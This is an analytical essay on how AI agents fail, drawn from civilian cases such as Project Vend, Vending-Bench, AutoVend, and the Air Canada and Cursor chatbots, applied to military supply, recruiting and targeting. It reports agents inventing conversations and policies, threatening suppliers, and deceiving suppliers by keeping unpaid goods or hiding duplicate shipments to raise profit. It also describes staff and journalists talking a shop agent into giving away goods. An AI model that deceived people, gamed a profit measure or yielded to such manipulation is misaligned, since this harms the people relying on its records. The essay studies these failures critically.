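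Some errors can be undone, but only with delay and expense. If an agent sends a lorry of generator parts to the wrong depot and a dispatcher notices after two hours, the driver needs two hours to return to the start, and the parts arrive four hours late. If the dispatcher notices after eight hours, they arrive sixteen hours late. Restoring a database takes about as long whether someone notices the loss after one hour or five, but each hour the lorry travels the wrong way adds two hours to the delay. A location tracker that raises an alarm when the lorry leaves its route may therefore help more than a better procedure for turning lorries round. The headquarters could also send a second set of parts from a nearer depot, which counts as a recovery even though the original lorry is still on the wrong road.

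**Impossible to undo.** An agent prepares an intelligence summary for coalition partners and includes the date and place of a meeting that only four people attended, one of them an informant. An administrator can remove the message from 40 mailboxes in ten minutes, but anyone who has read it still knows what it said. The headquarters can warn the informant or move them to safety, which limits the damage but doesn't restore the secret. A strike on the wrong building can't be undone either.

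Safeguards against errors like these are useful only if they come before the action. The headquarters could hold outgoing summaries for an hour while a person checks them, which would work like Railway's delay if the partners can wait that long. It could also keep the details of sources out of the agent's reach, so the agent can't reveal them.

A task can also move from one group to another. In the Replit comparison above, an agent might remove a hospital from a list of protected sites. A technician can restore the entry in a minute, but if a planner has already used the shortened list and an aircraft has struck the hospital, restoring it won't undo the harm. The time available to correct the error therefore depends on how quickly others act on the list.

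### One target every 86 seconds

The US campaign against Iran in 2026, Operation Epic Fury, gives a rough idea of that pace. War on the Rocks, a publication on defence and foreign policy, reported that US Central Command used Claude through Palantir's Maven Smart System to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. The campaign's 13,000 strikes took place over 38 days, about one every four minutes. The programme behind Maven claims it can now manage 5,000 targets a day, or one every 17 seconds.

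The 86-second figure is an average rate of output, not the time an officer had to consider each target, so it does not by itself show that anyone was careless. Fifty officers working in parallel all day would have had 72 minutes per target. Planners may also have examined many of the sites long before the campaign began, and a listed target has not necessarily been struck.

It does show how far an error can spread before somebody catches it. Suppose the hospital disappears from the protected list and an analyst notices after ten minutes, about as long as Crane took to raise the alarm. At the reported pace, the system would have produced about seven more targets from the faulty list. If the analyst took six hours to notice, it would have produced 250. Most of those targets would be far from the hospital, but somebody would have to recheck them all during a campaign while new ones kept arriving.

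Because supervision during the action helps so little at this speed, more depends on testing beforehand. War on the Rocks argues that the Pentagon doesn't have enough capacity for that testing. A January 2026 strategy requires new frontier models to be adopted within 30 days of release, while the office for operational testing lost about half its staff in 2025. In the latest public figures, from 2024, Maven identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Those figures predate the campaign and cover object recognition, so they don't measure how well Claude ranked targets. But no newer public figures show that the gap has closed.

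### Scharre on operational risk

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger and Pentagon official, made a similar argument about weapons a decade earlier in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016). He compared a weapon that needs a person to choose each target with one that selects and attacks targets by itself. Either can malfunction, but the person operating the first weapon can stop after a single mistake, while the autonomous weapon can repeat its mistake until somebody intervenes or it runs out of ammunition.

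For Scharre, then, the danger depends on both the probability of a failure and the damage the system could do before a person regains control. He drew on the theory of "normal accidents", which holds that complex systems whose parts affect one another quickly will sometimes fail in ways nobody foresaw, however careful the designers are. Testing can make such failures rarer but cannot rule them out. He also warned that weapons of the same type share the same flaws, so a whole fleet could fail at once.

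Scharre's argument applies fairly well to software agents. The damage a system does before someone stops it is roughly its rate of harmful actions times how long it takes to stop it, up to a limit set by what the system can reach. A weapon's limit depends on its magazine and range, and an agent's depends on what its credentials allow. The PocketOS agent reached its limit almost at once, because a single request deleted the database and the volume's backups. Faster human intervention would not have helped, but a token without permission to delete live data would have prevented the loss. Scharre's warning about fleets also applies, because if a headquarters runs fifty copies of one agent, all fifty have the same faults.

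The comparison is weaker for a system like Maven, which proposes targets for people to approve and so keeps the human check that Scharre wanted. His argument counts against Maven only to the extent that this check has become a formality, and the average pace of the Iran campaign is not enough to establish that.

### The objection that most military agents do paperwork

Many of the publicly described military uses of AI agents are clerical, such as searching policy documents, writing code and checking compliance, though the armed forces do not appear to have published a breakdown of their agents by task. Discussing missiles may therefore seem out of proportion to what these agents currently do. One could argue that most errors will be like the deleted maintenance records, and that a headquarters with good backups will fix them by the end of the day.

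This is a strong objection, and the civilian record supports it. Even in the PocketOS deletion, the data was recovered after seeming completely lost for two days. An army that keeps tested copies at a separate site and knows whom to call should expect to lose little more than time to most clerical errors by agents. Commanders would be overreacting if they refused to let an agent file leave requests because of the deletion of a car-rental database.

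Clerical work is not always reversible. A clerk may maintain both a leave roster and a list of protected sites, and an agent could edit either with the same tools. An error in the roster may delay a soldier's holiday until someone restores last night's copy, but if the agent damages the list during a campaign, an aircraft may strike a protected site before anyone looks for the backup. A nightly backup is therefore enough for the roster, while a person needs to approve each change to the list before it takes effect.

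## Shop-running agents and military supply

People usually notice a deleted database within minutes, but a wrong entry in a stock record can go unnoticed for months. Keeping stock records accurate is a large part of a supply clerk's work. The best-known civilian trial of an agent in a similar job took place in an office snack shop.

### Project Vend

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad where customers paid. The agent, which the staff nicknamed Claudius, chose the products, set the prices, ordered stock and answered customers.

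According to Anthropic, the agent could search the web, change prices at the checkout and talk to customers, who were Anthropic employees, on the messaging service Slack. It kept notes on its cash and stock because the shop's full history was too long for the model to process at once. It also had a simulated email tool for contacting wholesalers and asking for physical help. Andon Labs played the wholesaler without making this clear to the agent, and its staff came to the office to fill the shelves. The trial therefore tested the agent's decisions and record-keeping.

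The shop lost money. The agent was good at finding suppliers, and soon found two sellers of a Dutch chocolate milk that an employee had requested. But for a time it told customers to send payments to a made-up account on Venmo, a payment app. It also quoted prices for tungsten cubes, which were popular among the staff, without checking what they cost. Its steepest loss came from buying many cubes that it then priced below what it had paid. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, the agent replied that it would keep the request in mind.

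Customers also talked the agent into giving discounts. When an employee pointed out that nearly all of its customers qualified for the staff discount, the agent said it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

On 31 March the agent described a conversation about restocking with Sarah from Andon Labs, but nobody called Sarah worked there. When a real employee said so, the agent threatened to find another restocking service, and later claimed to have signed its contract in person at the home address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family. The next morning it promised to deliver goods wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic could not explain what had set this off or how the agent returned to normal.

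The agent's invented conversation with Sarah is a more useful warning for a supply headquarters than its claim to be wearing a blazer, which got more attention but was obviously false. A false note that Sarah has confirmed Tuesday's delivery would look like any other note. Because the agent relies on its notes for memory, it could treat the invented confirmation as fact weeks later.

### What changed in phase two

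Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports on a second phase with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. The agent's stock system now always showed what each item had cost. The agent also got software to track customers, suppliers and orders; a web browser to check prices and delivery times; and a way to collect payment before it ordered. It still could not pay suppliers itself, so a person checked every purchase.

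Anthropic also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive, to set targets and approve financial decisions, and a third that designed and ordered custom clothing and other merchandise.

Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and the business opened machines in New York and London. Anthropic counts making the agent follow procedures among the changes that helped most. When a customer asked for a new product, the agent's prompt now told it to check the price and delivery time before answering. It then quoted higher prices and longer waits, but both were more realistic. Anthropic's summary was that "bureaucracy matters", which is encouraging for armed forces because they already have many procedures.

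The chief executive helped less. Discounts fell by about 80 percent after it arrived, but it approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it refused, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic suspects it may even have held the business back, and notes that it ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and shared its blind spots. When an engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents were ready to go ahead until a staff member told them that US law has banned such contracts since 1958. A headquarters that had one agent draft supply orders and a copy of it approve them would run the same risk of both agents missing the same mistake.

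The shop did improve, but the cause is less certain. Anthropic changed the models, tools, prompts and organisation in overlapping steps, and its staff grew tired of haggling. No second shop kept the old arrangement for comparison. The people who watched the agent daily credit the procedures, which makes sense, but they did not test the effect of procedures separately.

### The simulated version

Andon Labs had tried the same business in simulation before it opened the shop. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) gave an agent $500 and a vending machine with a $2 daily fee. The agent looked up products, emailed suppliers and placed orders. It directed a helper agent that filled the machine, set prices and collected cash. Another model wrote the suppliers' replies, and a formula calculated daily sales from prices, variety, weather and the day of the week.

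A run lasted up to 2,000 messages but ended early if the agent failed to pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score was the agent's net worth, meaning its cash, the money still in the machine, and its unsold stock at wholesale prices.

Results could vary widely across five runs of the same model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218, but its worst run ended at $476 with no sales. OpenAI's o3-mini averaged $907, with a low of $369. One person finished with $844 after five hours, which was higher than most of the models' averages and all of their worst runs. However, a single attempt can't show how much people's results vary.

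Most of the bad runs began with a small mistake about a delivery. A supplier's confirmation gave an expected arrival date, and on the morning of that date the agent treated the goods as delivered and told its helper to stock the machine. The goods weren't due until later that day, so the helper reported an error. The agent only had to wait and check again.

In Sonnet's worst run, the agent declared the business closed, then found that a $2 fee was still being charged and tried to report this to the FBI as a financial crime. In o3-mini's worst run, the agent began writing its tools' names as ordinary text instead of calling them, and did no more business for about 1,300 messages. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock once, before a delivery arrived, and then sent the supplier daily threats that ended with a one-second deadline for a refund.

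The results do not fit well with the idea that the models failed because they ran out of memory. Sonnet's sales stopped on average 51 days after its memory had filled up, and when Backlund and Petersson tested a smaller model with three sizes of memory, it did worse with more.

### How newer models do

The 2025 results are now out of date. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes the successor test, in which the agent runs the business for a simulated year. Suppliers may cheat or go bankrupt, deliveries arrive late, and customers demand refunds. The agent again starts with $500, but it is scored only on its final bank balance. GPT-6 Astra averages $15,515 (± $1,074), and Claude Opus 5 averages $11,182 (± $2,094).

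Newer models do not always earn more. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 made $9,235, less than its predecessor, while GPT-6 Sol made $14,428 and Grok 4.7 made $10,537.

These balances can't be compared directly with the 2025 scores because the rules changed, but the steadiness of the agents' work can. In 2025 every model used its tools less as a run went on, whereas the leading models now use them at a constant rate all year. A breakdown like the FBI episode is therefore a poor prediction for the best current models.

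Errors of trust have lasted longer. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* quotes Andon Labs on a run where GPT-5.1 paid a supplier before having an order specification, and the supplier turned out to have gone out of business. The models also have a lot of room to improve. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* gives Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 a year, roughly four times the best model's average, though nobody seems to have earned that much in the test.

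Andon Labs has continued its real-world trials alongside the simulation. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) counts seven physical machines in offices, where Andon Labs staff may help an agent with ordering and restocking for a fee. In 2026 the company gave an agent $100,000 and a street shop with two human employees, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Agents that must invent their own businesses and find real customers have struggled more. One example in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a same-day funeral programme printing business, had made two sales and lost $503.

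### Twenty machines and one warehouse

A military supply section forecasts what its units will use, orders it, tracks what arrives and leaves, and decides who gets scarce parts. We can learn little about how an agent would allocate scarce parts from watching it run a single vending machine, because no other machine competes for the stock.

*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation that more closely resembles military supply. One agent ran 20 simulated vending machines in factories, campuses, housing blocks, offices and commercial sites for 180 days, all supplied from one warehouse. New stock took three days to reach the warehouse, and sending someone to refill a machine cost 35 yuan. The researchers based demand on sales records from 99 real machines.

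They compared five models with a conventional stock-control program, which sets a target for each product from the past 30 days of demand and orders enough to reach it. Four of the five did worse than the program. GPT-6.1 Sol beat it in all three of its runs, finishing with about 309,000 yuan on average against the program's 211,000.

These mistakes are familiar in military supply, where a depot can be full while a forward unit has nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 in charge, machines were completely empty on a quarter of all machine-days, and the gaps persisted even when the warehouse held suitable products. In one run with the Chinese model Kimi K3, the agent had the warehouse's total count of 4,701 items but planned 49 transfers without checking whether the specific products were in stock, and all 49 failed. In another Kimi run, the agent kept reordering the same bundle of 21 products, even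 though it already had 2,158 units of one of them.

On day 163, GLM-5.3-Flash submitted a request for more units than the warehouse had, corrected it, and repeated the mistake five days later. Shi and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations and ran each model only three times in one simulated world, so the cases do not show how common such errors are.

Armed forces already have stock-control software, so the fair test for a supply agent is whether it does better than that software. For now, it may be safer to let a formula set the quantities and have the agent do what the formula can't, such as reading a supplier's email about a delay and following up on the order.

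### A false delivery in a resupply cycle

This example, with invented figures, applies the delivery mistake from Vending-Bench to a battalion's supply of alternators. The mechanics install four alternators a week. Every Monday the depot delivers what the battalion ordered the Monday before, and the agent then orders enough to bring the total of stock plus any outstanding orders up to 12.

In week 1 the shelf holds eight alternators, so the agent orders four more. On Monday of week 2 the depot's lorry delivers the pallet to a neighbouring battalion by mistake. The agent records the four as received because the expected date has come. From then on its stock record is four too high, even though every later delivery arrives as it should.

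| Monday, after the delivery | On record | On the shelf |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Week 2 | 8 | 4 |
| Week 3 | 8 | 4 |
| Week 4 | 8 | 4 |

For two weeks, every vehicle that needs an alternator gets one. The mechanics take the last one on Friday, and four more arrive on Monday. But the battalion has lost its reserve, which it needs in week 4, when it joins an attack and seven alternators fail. The record shows eight in stock, but there are only four, so three vehicles stand idle. The record may also have done harm at brigade level, because an officer sharing out scarce alternators would have seen a well-stocked battalion and sent them elsewhere.

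Requiring a signature would catch the error on Monday of week 2. If the software accepts a delivery only when a storekeeper has signed for it, the agent cannot record a pallet that never came. This enforced permission takes few resources. Without it, a count on any later Monday would catch the error, since the shelf would hold four alternators instead of eight.

The delivery check and the shelf count can fail together. If the agent prints the delivery form with the quantity already filled in, a busy storekeeper may sign it without opening the boxes. If the counting sheet already shows eight, the person counting may glance at the shelf and write eight. Each check then repeats the agent's record, so it is better to leave the quantity blank on both forms.

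The example is worse than Vending-Bench in one respect, because a supply system that lets an agent record a delivery by itself returns no error when the record is wrong. In the Vending-Bench simulation, an error message revealed the mistake within the hour, and the trouble came from what the agent did next.

### What signatures and item numbers can stop

Skeptics of the comparison can fairly say that Claudius had a fridge and a chat channel, while an army has item numbers, signed receipts, stock counts and auditors. Several of the shop's failures would not arise in a battalion. A supply section doesn't set prices, so it can't sell below cost, and it doesn't need to please customers with discounts. However, an agent that gives the last two pumps to the first person who asks has a similar fault.

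The military equivalent of the invented payment account might be an invented item number. NATO countries identify supplies with a 13-digit stock number, and ordering software can reject any number that is not in the catalogue. That would stop an invented number, but not a real number for the wrong part. If an agent orders the pump for a different vehicle, the order passes the check, and a mechanic discovers the mistake when trying to fit the pump.

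Audits also tend to miss opportunities that an agent passed up, because they mostly examine what somebody did. If a neighbouring unit offers a spare engine and the agent replies that it will keep the offer in mind, as Claudius did when offered $100 for soft drinks, an auditor will find no order, receipt or missing item.

Rules do not guarantee good records either. The US Defense Department failed its first full financial audit in 2018 and every annual audit through 2024. Those audits cover far more than spare parts, and a given battalion's parts records may be accurate. But a headquarters should find out how often its stock counts disagree with its records before it relies on those records to catch an agent's errors.

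On balance, the sceptics have the stronger argument wherever a person still handles the goods and signs for them. Their argument weakens if a headquarters brings in agents to save labour and cuts stock counts as well as typing.

### How quickly mistakes come to light

Customers kept testing the shop's records by buying things, an advantage that military stores often lack. Suppose a shop's records show ten cans more than it has, and it sells five a day. The shelf will be empty two days before the records say so, and a customer will complain. Now suppose a battalion's records list a spare engine that it doesn't have, and it needs such an engine about once in four years. With one stock count a year, the error will last six months on average, and much longer if the person counting ticks the engine off a list without checking that it is there.

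Military demand is also harder to learn. A shopkeeper can see what sold the day before, but a unit that stores parts for a war sees only peacetime use, which may be close to zero for the items it would need most. The stock-control program in *AutoVend* uses data from the past 30 days, which suits snacks. Without adjustment, this method would cut war stocks of any part that nobody had requested recently, as would an agent that forecast from recent use.

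However, the agents made poor use of quick feedback. Claudius brought back its discount codes, and GLM-5.3-Flash repeated its failed request. Shi and colleagues compared an early month of each run with a late one and found that assets grew more slowly in the later month in 13 of 15 runs, though the weather, holidays and stock levels had also changed. An agent moved from a shop to a military store may therefore not do much worse if feedback is slower.

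A lack of feedback hurts the agent's supervisors more than the agent. Anthropic's staff saw the shop agent's bad price quotes within weeks and rewrote its procedures. In a military store that issues little stock, supervisors would have to create their own feedback, for example by running an exercise with wartime demand or by planting a known error in the records and timing how long it takes someone to notice.

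### Why profit is a poor measure of readiness

*Vending-Bench 2* gives an agent no credit for goods it still holds on the last day. This is reasonable for a shop, but a war reserve consists entirely of unused goods. An agent trained or selected for its bank balance would have an incentive to run the reserve down.

The standard formula for this kind of decision makes the problem plain. The rule-based program in *AutoVend* uses what economists call the newsvendor critical ratio:

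share of periods in which stock should cover demand = cost of a shortage ÷ (cost of a shortage + cost of a surplus)

A shop that loses two yuan of profit when it runs out of a drink and one yuan when a drink goes unsold should stock enough to meet demand two-thirds of the time. If a shortage costs 99 times as much as a surplus, the figure rises to 99 percent. A shop can find both costs in its accounts, but a commander has to decide how much weight to give a missing fuel pump on the morning of an attack. If the commander sets that number badly, the agent will order too many pumps or too few.

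Good sales at one site can also make up for empty shelves at another. In *AutoVend*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 more than doubled its starting money this way, despite leaving many machines empty. Military readiness does not add up across units like this, because a well-stocked battalion does not make up for one that has run out of ammunition. Nor does having one vehicle part make up for lacking another that the same repair needs. A shop is doing well with 90 percent of its products in stock, but if a repair needs five different parts and each is in stock 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, mechanics can start at once only 59 percent of the time.

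A profit score can reward false records. Andon Labs reports that all three models in its September 2026 tests deceived suppliers. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 followed a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Both practices raise a bank balance. In a military supply chain, the supplier is on the same side, so a battalion that hides a duplicate shipment of alternators keeps the extras from another battalion.

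A better score would measure how well the stock serves its purpose. In a simulated campaign, an evaluator could suddenly double demand, cut one road, and measure how many vehicles the worst-supplied battalion can move the next day. The evaluator could also compare the agent's records with the actual stock and deduct points for every difference, even those that did no harm.

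## Customer-service bots that invented policy

Air Canada and the company behind the coding tool Cursor both had customers who believed a support chatbot's false statements about company policy. Such statements are harder to catch than errors in a stock record, which a storekeeper can check by counting what is on the shelf. A statement about a rule can only be checked against the rule's text, and someone who has the text would seldom need to ask.

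### The bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and the same day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver. The airline sells cheaper tickets to people travelling because of a death in the family. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could still claim the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page with the opposite rule, which allowed no discount after the trip.

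Moffatt paid full price for two one-way tickets, then applied for the discount on 17 November. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides could not agree on a refund. Moffatt took the claim to the tribunal, which handles small disputes in British Columbia.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He wrote that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. Air Canada also pointed out that the correct rule was on another page. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why customers should trust that page more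 than the chatbot, or why they should have to check one against the other.

He found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had not taken reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate, and Moffatt had lost money by reasonably relying on the chatbot's answer. He ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees. Business Law Today notes that this was not a court decision.

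The Air Canada case is weaker evidence about language models than its fame suggests. The airline never disclosed how its chatbot worked, and the conversation took place almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The wrong answer may have come from a badly written or outdated script. It is better evidence of how a reasonable person treats an official answer.

### The login rule at Cursor

In April 2025 the program Cursor began logging users out when they switched computers. When one user asked why, a support bot replied in an email signed "Sam" that "one device per subscription" was "a core security feature", eWeek reported. The company had no such rule, and its founders blamed an AI system for the reply.

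Users spread the supposed policy to other developers through a post on the forums Hacker News and Reddit, and some of those developers reported cancelling their subscriptions (Goldman, 2025, *A customer support AI went rogue*). The bot itself had told several customers about the rule, according to a New York Times report quoted in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039*.

Michael Truell, a co-founder, then wrote on Reddit that Cursor had no such policy. The logouts came from a bug that affected slow connections, according to a report by The Register quoted in Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*. The company fixed the bug, refunded the developer who had raised the problem, and began labelling AI-written support emails.

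The bot may have drawn its rule from existing text. Cursor's own forum has undated replies, written in the company's voice, that come close to it. A reply in *2nd Computer on PRO license?* allows several machines but says the policy is probably not written down anywhere, since it may change. A reply in *Auto logout frequently when use in [Maybe] multiple devices* says users can use Cursor on only one machine at a time. Cursor does not seem to have disclosed what text its bot worked from, but the model may have turned "one machine at a time" into "one device per subscription". A developer with a laptop and a desktop could use both, one at a time, under the first rule but not under the second.

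### Where an invented rule comes from

When asked for a rule, a language model continues the text with something that resembles one. Many software companies limit how many devices a customer can use and cite security as the reason, so Sam's reply was a likely continuation of a question about logouts. The real cause of the logouts was a bug that the company's engineers had not yet found.

A model is most likely to invent policy when it does not have the right text. The text may not exist, as seems to have happened at Cursor, or it may sit in a file that the surrounding software never passes to the model. Sometimes the model receives two texts that conflict and produces a compromise that nobody approved. A customer can also make invention more likely by asking a question that implies a policy exists, such as "What is your policy on second computers?"

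Customers have little reason to doubt a made-up policy. As PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* says, it looks real when it comes through a company's own support channel. At Cursor, the false rule also explained what users could see on their screens. Some of them called the rule "asinine", but they took for granted that it existed.

### Staff Sgt. Star

The closest military match is a chatbot that answers questions about regulations. *AI-powered chatbot helps streamline Army recruiting* (Dietz, 2026) describes Staff Sgt. Star, which the US Army built for its recruiters in under three months. In July it had about 12,000 authorised users, and the Army expected up to 28,000 by November. A recruiter can ask which waiver an applicant needs to enlist despite something normally disqualifying.

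Staff Sgt. Star draws its answers from regulations and guidance that its developers have chosen, a method called retrieval. Suppose a recruiter asks whether a 42-year-old who has never served can enlist. A model on its own would answer from its training data, which may contain an older age limit. With retrieval, the software first searches the approved documents and adds relevant passages to the text that the model receives. One of these might come from the enlistment regulation, which the U.S. Army (2026) revised in March to raise the maximum age to 42. The model would then most likely paraphrase that passage.

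Giving the model the relevant documents reduces invention because it no longer has to fill a gap. If the search finds nothing relevant, the software can return "no rule found" without calling the model at all, which is more reliable than instructing the model not to guess. The choice of documents also matters. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reports that GenAI.mil checks answers against stored Google search results by default, and that some service members worry about the quality of those results.

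Retrieval still leaves errors that are harder to spot, because the answer may quote a real rule. In the simplest case, the rule has changed. On 22 January 2026, according to Task & Purpose, the Army secretary rescinded a 2020 directive that had given his office the decision on waivers for some recruits with mental health conditions or a record of misconduct. Those decisions moved to recruiting commanders. Then the March regulation dropped the waiver for a single conviction for marijuana possession. A chatbot with last year's documents would send one applicant's file to the wrong office and ask another for a waiver that is no longer required. Dietz writes that a developer simply removes an outdated document, but someone must first notice the change and then find every slide and summary that repeats the old rule.

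The search can miss an exception because it returns only some passages, and the exception may be in one it leaves out. A recruiter's question may also omit a fact that decides the answer. The new marijuana rule covers one conviction, so an experienced colleague who was asked about an applicant with "a marijuana record" would ask how many convictions the applicant had. The regulation also relies on two other documents for medical standards, so an answer based on the regulation alone could be accurate but incomplete.

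When two approved documents conflict, the model may follow whichever one the search ranks first. A lawyer would ask which is newer and which comes from the higher authority. Software can make some of these checks if every passage is labeled with its date and issuer.

Approved documents can also contain mistakes. The Moffatt ruling lists tickets at C$794.98 and C$845.38 but gives their total as C$1,630.36, ten dollars too low. A retrieval system that worked perfectly would still repeat the wrong total.

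For recruiting, most of this is tolerable. Officials review waiver files case by case and should catch many of the errors, although they will never see the file of a 42-year-old whom a recruiter has turned away. Neither Dietz nor MeriTalk, which also reported on the tool, gives figures for its accuracy. An Army specialist quoted by MeriTalk says it reduces the demands on senior recruiters and station commanders, but they are the people most likely to know of an exception. An outdated document in the chatbot could mislead thousands of recruiters, far more than the one station misled by a senior recruiter with an outdated idea. The developers also plan to let Staff Sgt. Star perform tasks, and then it could file the wrong form as well as recommend it.

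### Rules of engagement

Rules of engagement set out whom and what a force may attack, and in what circumstances. Like recruiting rules, they are written documents that superiors issue and amend, so a headquarters might expect the same kind of chatbot to handle both.

But the rules of engagement leave many questions unanswered. They use terms such as "hostile intent", and commanders and the troops on the spot have to judge whether a man digging beside a road at night is showing it. Judge advocates, the military's uniformed lawyers, advise them. Some decisions go much higher. In WBUR's *Is the U.S. fighting a war without rules?* (2026), the former judge advocate Mark Nevitt explains that a pre-planned attack on a warship would probably go up to the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Lyngaas (2026), in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using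 AI*, reports that the law holds commanders responsible for lethal targeting decisions but sets no explicit limits on where they may use AI in making them. A commander could therefore consult a chatbot, but would remain responsible for acting on its answer.

The right text is also more likely to be missing. Much of the detail in rules of engagement is classified, and *Marine Corps Designates GenAI.mil as Enterprise Generative AI Platform* (Smith, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps forbids classified data on GenAI.mil. A marine who asks GenAI.mil about the current rules is therefore asking for text that the model should not have. The model, whose knowledge of military language is already patchy, may then answer from an old manual or the news. The news would have been a poor guide in March 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was saying that the United States was fighting Iran without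 "stupid" rules of engagement. Such a remark doesn't change the written rules, but a search could return it as if it did.

People need time to check an answer. A planner with a week can take it to a lawyer, and an officer in an operations centre with twenty minutes may be able to reach one. AI-supported targeting is faster and leaves less time. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics at a Washington hearing in September warned that it may outpace human authentication.

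A soldier at a checkpoint has only seconds to act and no time to consult a chatbot, so its errors are more likely to reach the soldier weeks earlier, through a training slide or the pocket card that summarises the unit's rules. Suppose the rules allow soldiers to fire at "a person who is about to attack", and a model drafting the card shortens this to "a person who is armed". That change in wording is about as small as the one that may have happened at Cursor, but it could get a policeman killed at a checkpoint where the local police carry rifles. The opposite error could lead a soldier to hold fire for too long.

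Human advice has faults too. The lawyer may be out of reach, and a soldier's memory of a briefing may be less reliable than a chatbot that has the right document. This is a good argument for software that finds the current rule and displays it word for word, with its date and issuer, but not for letting the software decide how the rule applies to the man by the road, since retrieval can't supply a judgement that the text leaves open.

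### Compensation and discipline

Rivers could award Moffatt roughly what the airline's mistake had cost. Money can't undo the consequences for a soldier who fires because of a wrong rule, and the soldier may face discipline or a trial. Military courts, like civilian ones, do not normally excuse a mistake about the law, although an honest mistake about the facts can be a defence. No court seems to have decided how much it would help a soldier's case if the mistake came from an official chatbot.

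Caution does not guarantee safety either. *UN report says drug boat strikes are war crimes* (Campbell, 2026) reports a UN expert's view that US strikes on alleged drug boats may be war crimes, and adds that troops who refuse to carry them out could face serious consequences. A soldier who relies on a chatbot's wrong legal advice may commit a crime by obeying an unlawful order or be punished for refusing a lawful one.

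Smith reports that Marine Corps rules require users to verify GenAI.mil's output independently before putting it in official products, and hold them accountable for the result. Rivers thought it unreasonable to expect an airline's customer to check a chatbot's answers. The difference is partly justified, because marines have training and a duty of care that passengers lack. But a recruiter who looks up every answer in the regulation saves little time by asking the chatbot, and one who doesn't will be blamed for errors caused by a document that somebody else forgot to remove.

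*The Bot Gave Away the Store*, a law-journal article, argues that businesses should have to honour their chatbots' promises because they will then invest in oversight and safeguards. Armed forces could create a similar incentive without lawsuits by making a named office answerable for each chatbot's documents. That office could log every question and answer, along with the passages used to produce the answer. An investigator could then see whether a soldier had relied on a rule that the official tool displayed as current. When the office found an outdated document, it could write to everyone who had received an answer based on it.

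## Agents deceived by users and by enemies

Moffatt and Cursor's customers got wrong answers to honest questions. Agents also face people who want them to fail, for fun, for money or to win a war. The best-known civilian examples come from Anthropic's office shop, where the company's own staff were the first to try to make the agent fail.

### Employees and journalists against a shopkeeper

Anthropic reports that employees tried to make the shop agent misbehave as soon as they could message it. The agent refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances, but it was much easier to persuade it to give discounts. It handed out discount codes, lowered prices it had already quoted when other customers cited those codes, and gave away items ranging from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. Anthropic did not state the total losses. The steepest loss came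 from underpriced tungsten cubes, so haggling explains only part of the total.

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests but also to be helpful. Anthropic suspects that the training to be helpful made the agent too willing to grant favours.

The second phase used newer models and better tools but added no new defences against manipulation, and some tricks still worked. While staff were voting on a name for the new chief-executive agent, one employee claimed that a whole part of the company had backed a joke name suggested by a colleague, Mihir. The shop agent accepted this without evidence. It then treated the vote on a name as a vote on who would be chief executive and announced that Mihir had won, so Anthropic's staff had to take the post back from him.

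Anthropic's employees eventually lost interest in testing the shop, so the company offered it to a newsroom. The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025), by columnist Joanna Stern, describes a three-week trial that began in mid-November 2025. The agent started with $1,000 and at first ran on an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. While it had only a handful of customers, it was strict and ruled out buying a PlayStation 5 "under any conditions".

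Then nearly 70 journalists joined the chat. One reporter, Katherine Long, spent hours and more than 140 messages persuading the agent that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it then announced two hours of free goods. Her colleague Rob Barry accused it of breaking a made-up company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat and demanded that it stop charging for goods. It cut every price to zero. The agent also bought a PlayStation 5, a live fish and some wine, and gave them all away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red. The headline mentions only "hundreds of dollars", probably because the newspaper later returned the PlayStation.

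At that stage Stern had to approve every purchase. She presumably approved the PlayStation because she wanted to see what would happen, and an approval step does little if the approver has no reason to refuse.

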